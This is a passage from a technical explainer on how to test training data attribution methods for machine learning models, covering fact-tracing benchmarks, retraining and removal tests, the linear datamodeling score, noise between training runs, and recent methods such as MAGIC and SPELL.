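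On the function task with 50 facts, TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. In the same comparison, EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian with less compute, fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, documents that copied the format of the questions but concerned other functions, TRAK's score fell to zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the name of an invented function is a rare word.

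Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in each document carried the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document drowned them out. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradients of the usual loss $-\log p$ and of the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ are related by

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

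As the model becomes sure of a token, the factor $1-p$ goes to zero and the token almost disappears from the score, even if it is the one that states the fact. The low-loss penalty therefore also applies to single tokens. Switching to log-odds removes this factor. For a simple product of gradients on the hardest function dataset, the share of correct documents found rose from 1% to 35% with log-odds alone, to 30% with only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, and to 100% with both changes. Log-odds also improved results by up to 4.9 times in retraining tests on the older fact-tracing benchmark, so the benefit wasn't limited to invented facts.

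This benchmark can still mark a faithful score as wrong. With 50 documents per fact, removing any one may change nothing, so a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect might rank all 50 low. A distractor that copies the form of the question may also have helped the model answer in that form. The benchmark is therefore better suited to finding the documents that supplied a fact than to finding everything that raised the probability of the answer.

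### Remove, retrain and compare

Tests with planted data measure how well a method attributes planted behaviour. To test an attribution of an ordinary output, a researcher has to change the ordinary training data. A retraining test for panels can work as follows.

1. Draw the queries at random, and fix the number $k$ of examples to remove before seeing any results.
2. For each query, prepare three reduced training sets: one without the method's top $k$, one without $k$ random examples of the same class or length, and one without the $k$ closest look-alikes according to a strong similarity baseline.
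3. Train several models on each reduced set and on the full set, using the same random seeds for all of them.
4. Measure the change in the loss on the query, and on a few unrelated queries.

Removing random examples shows how much the output changes when the model simply has less data. Removing look-alikes shows whether the method adds anything to resemblance. This comparison matters most for inspection, and it reversed BM25's lead in fact tracing, where removing the examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy over three times as much as removing those BM25 chose. Testing unrelated queries shows whether the removed examples affected this output in particular or the whole model, as RelatIF's outliers did.

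If none of the removals changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, or the training set may contain enough similar examples to replace the removed ones. Repeating the test with a larger $k$ can help distinguish these cases. A removal that changes the output shows that the group mattered, but not whether any single member did.

With 20 queries and five seeds, this design needs 300 models trained on reduced data and five on the full data. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but researchers usually run much smaller tests on language models. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retrained a small model of literary texts to test attributions for four generated sentences. Their method, DABGO, adjusts the model towards and away from a generated text and ranks training passages by how much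 the loss on each passage changes. Removing its top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the loss on the generated sentences more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding search. The result is encouraging, but four sentences are too few to show how often it would hold.

For their main comparison, Berdoz and colleagues used a version of the tail-patch, which takes one more training step on the top-ranked passages instead of removing them. They measured the size of the change in the generated text's probability, regardless of direction. On the literary texts, a step on TrackStar's choices changed the probability by 51% to 62%, depending on the number of passages, while a step on random passages changed it by 43% to 54%. Without that random control, a reader could easily have mistaken TrackStar's figure for strong evidence of influence. DABGO's choices changed the probability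 by 98% to 471%.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top $k$ tests one end of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether all the scores together can predict the effects of arbitrary changes to the data. The researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set and trains a model on each. Let $f(S_j)$ be the measured output for the query, with larger values meaning that the model favours the output more. The attribution, with score $w_i$ for example $z_i$, predicts

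$$\hat f(S_j)=\sum_{z_i\in S_j} w_i .$$

A constant could be added, but it would not affect the order. The LDS for the query is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the measurements:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big([\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)],\,[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)]\big)=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the predicted and measured ranks of subset $j$. The last form applies when there are no ties. Researchers usually report the average over many queries.

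Suppose there are five subsets, and compare the same predictions with two possible sets of measurements.

| Subset | Predicted rank | Measured rank, first case | Measured rank, second case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the first case, four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is $1-24/120=0.8$. In the second case, the squared differences add up to 22 and the LDS is $1-132/120=-0.1$, about what a useless attribution would get. A real test would need far more than five subsets, because a random order of five would score 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

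An attribution can have excellent panels of top-ranked examples and still have a low LDS. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) shows why by simplifying the score. If the effects of training examples add up, the ordinary correlation between two sets of predictions over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation between the two lists of attribution scores. That correlation depends on every training example, while a panel shows only a few.

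Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples. Five of them each have a true effect of 10, and the rest have effects of size 0.2, half positive and half negative. The squared effects add up to 500 for the five large ones and about 2,000 for the others. A method that scores the five exactly right, but gives the others the right size with random signs, has a perfect top five. Its correlation with the true effects is only $500/2500=0.2$. A second method scores the five as zero and gets all the others right. Its top five includes none of the most important examples, yet its correlation is $2000/\sqrt{2000\times2500}$, or about 0.89.

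The LDS therefore avoids judging a whole ranking by its top examples, but a high LDS does not guarantee that the panel shows the right ones. Removing a panel's examples from the training data and retraining the model is a better test of that particular panel.

### Retraining has its own noise

Retraining can serve as ground truth only if it gives much the same result each time. K and Søgaard computed leave-one-out effects for small networks on two handwriting tasks, with about 1,000 and 800 training images. They then changed the initial weights and computed the effects again. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.04 on the first task and 0.004 on the second, so the effects for one network barely predicted those for another. Changing only the order of the training data gave correlations almost as low.

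TracIn's scores were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.94 between networks with different initial weights. Consistency doesn't make them more faithful, since a ranking by raw pixels doesn't depend on the network and would have a correlation of 1. K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over many models. Averaging over 20 models made most estimates more stable, but on the second task the leave-one-out effects were still no better than noise.

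In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained models repeatedly with and without each training image and tested whether its average effect on each test image could be distinguished from zero. On a set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the average p-value was 0.69 when the initial weights varied, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. A minority of training-test pairs showed consistent effects, and they advise researchers to use attribution only for those. They also warn that estimates from gradient cosine seemed much more certain than the leave-one-out effects they were supposed to approximate.

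The effect of removing a group of examples is easier to detect than the effect of removing one. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,570 runs with the example and as many without it. If removing 100 examples raises the average loss by 0.1, about 16 runs with the group and 16 without it are enough.

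Another solution is to fix all the randomness. The researcher keeps the initial weights and the order of the data, and sets the weight of each removed example to zero so that the batches don't shift. Any change in the output then comes from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a method for predicting the effects of removals, point out that this changes the question. With random training, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ splits into two parts:

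$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it comes from randomness in training rather than from the data. Fixing that randomness makes it zero, but the result then applies to only one training run. That suits a question about a deployed model, but a claim about the dataset, or about models trained on it in general, requires averaging over seeds.

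Some disagreement with retraining may also arise because the methods estimate a different quantity. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions on deep networks come closer to the effect of slight fine-tuning than to the effect of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the setting they show in detail, none of the estimates they tested tracked the average leave-one-out effect, but the gradient scores were related to the effect of one additional training step. A method can therefore fail a retraining test and still be right about what a small update would do, though that is of little help to a reader who wants to know where an output came from.

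Researchers run most of these tests on small models. Nguyen and colleagues found that leave-one-out effects became noisier from a two-layer network to a three-layer one to a vision transformer. A method that passes on a small model may do worse on a large one, where the same test takes too much compute to run. The best available substitute is to test the method on models of several sizes and see whether the results change steadily.

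### Scores in 2025 and 2026

MAGIC set a new standard for the LDS in 2025. It gives every training example a weight, with 1 for present and 0 for removed, and treats the final loss on the query as a function $f(w)$ of the whole list of weights. It then computes the exact derivative of that function and predicts that removing a set $S$ will change the loss by

$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

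The usual influence function computes its derivative with a formula that assumes training has reached the lowest point of the loss. MAGIC instead works backwards through the actual training run, computing at each step how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final loss.

Ilyas and Engstrom compared its predictions with the results of retraining after removing a random 1% of the data, with all other randomness fixed. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Much of the earlier methods' failure therefore came from approximating the derivative badly. Using the derivative works well for small removals, but the scores fell when larger shares of the data were removed, because the derivative describes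 only small changes.

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query takes 15 minutes on one high-end processor, which is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but a thousand queries take far longer than with either. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which standard training often doesn't. One fix is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

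Chen and colleagues tried to share computation between queries. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so their method, SPELL, picks a few informative combinations and estimates the rest. They tested 500 queries on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of children's stories. They retrained 300 models for each fraction of the data they removed.

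| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. Chen and colleagues also built MAGE, a method meant to match the true scores as closely as possible. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's error relative to the size of the true scores was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was lower, at 0.34. The error measure gives most weight to queries with large scores, while the LDS weights every query equally, so a method can have a low overall error and still do badly on a typical query.

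These figures aren't directly comparable to the LDS values for TRAK or datamodels in older papers, because those papers often removed half the data and averaged over random seeds. The figures here also come from image classifiers and fine-tuning runs. No comparable test exists for full pretraining of a large language model. Such a test would take hundreds of pretraining runs.

Benchmarks for language models therefore mostly measure how useful attribution methods are. The 2025 benchmark DATE-LM tests them on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple baselines were sometimes competitive. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks and loses to them on others, which they blame on the many differences in how researchers built the datasets. A method's rank on one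 benchmark is thus weak support for using it on a new task.

### Which test to add

The right addition to manual inspection depends on what someone will do with the attribution.

| Purpose | Test to add | Result that counts against the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Random weights, class counts, a few planted errors | The ranking barely changes, or the planted errors don't appear |
| Claiming that a method is faithful | Removal tests and LDS on random queries, with several seeds | Removing look-alikes has as much effect |
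| Removing data | Retraining without the chosen data, and without an equal random amount | The behaviour remains, or random removal also stops it |
| Assigning credit or blame | Removing the whole source and all known copies, with several seeds | The change is no larger than the difference between ordinary reruns |

For debugging, the tests that need little compute are usually enough. A wrong lead wastes an afternoon of an engineer's time, and the engineer can check whether a suspected fault was the cause by fixing it and training again.

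A paper should support its research claim with both kinds of retraining test, because the LDS can miss errors at the top of the ranking and removing the top $k$ examples can miss errors lower down. It should also compare against the strongest available similarity baseline and, if the claim concerns large models, report how the results change with model size.

Someone who removes data to stop a harmful behaviour can retrain the model and measure whether the behaviour has disappeared and the model's other abilities have survived. If both are true, the removal has worked, even if some of the scores were wrong. If retraining is too expensive and they suppress the behaviour with further fine-tuning instead, success doesn't show that the listed examples had caused the behaviour.

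Using attributions to assign credit or blame requires the most caution. Removing every copy of an article can show that it mattered. But if two publishers supplied the copies, dividing the credit requires a rule, such as equal shares or Shapley values, and no experiment can show which rule is fair. A payment based on one training run could also go to someone else if the model were retrained with a different random seed. If the dispute is about copying, a distinctive match between the output and the work is often better evidence than any influence score.
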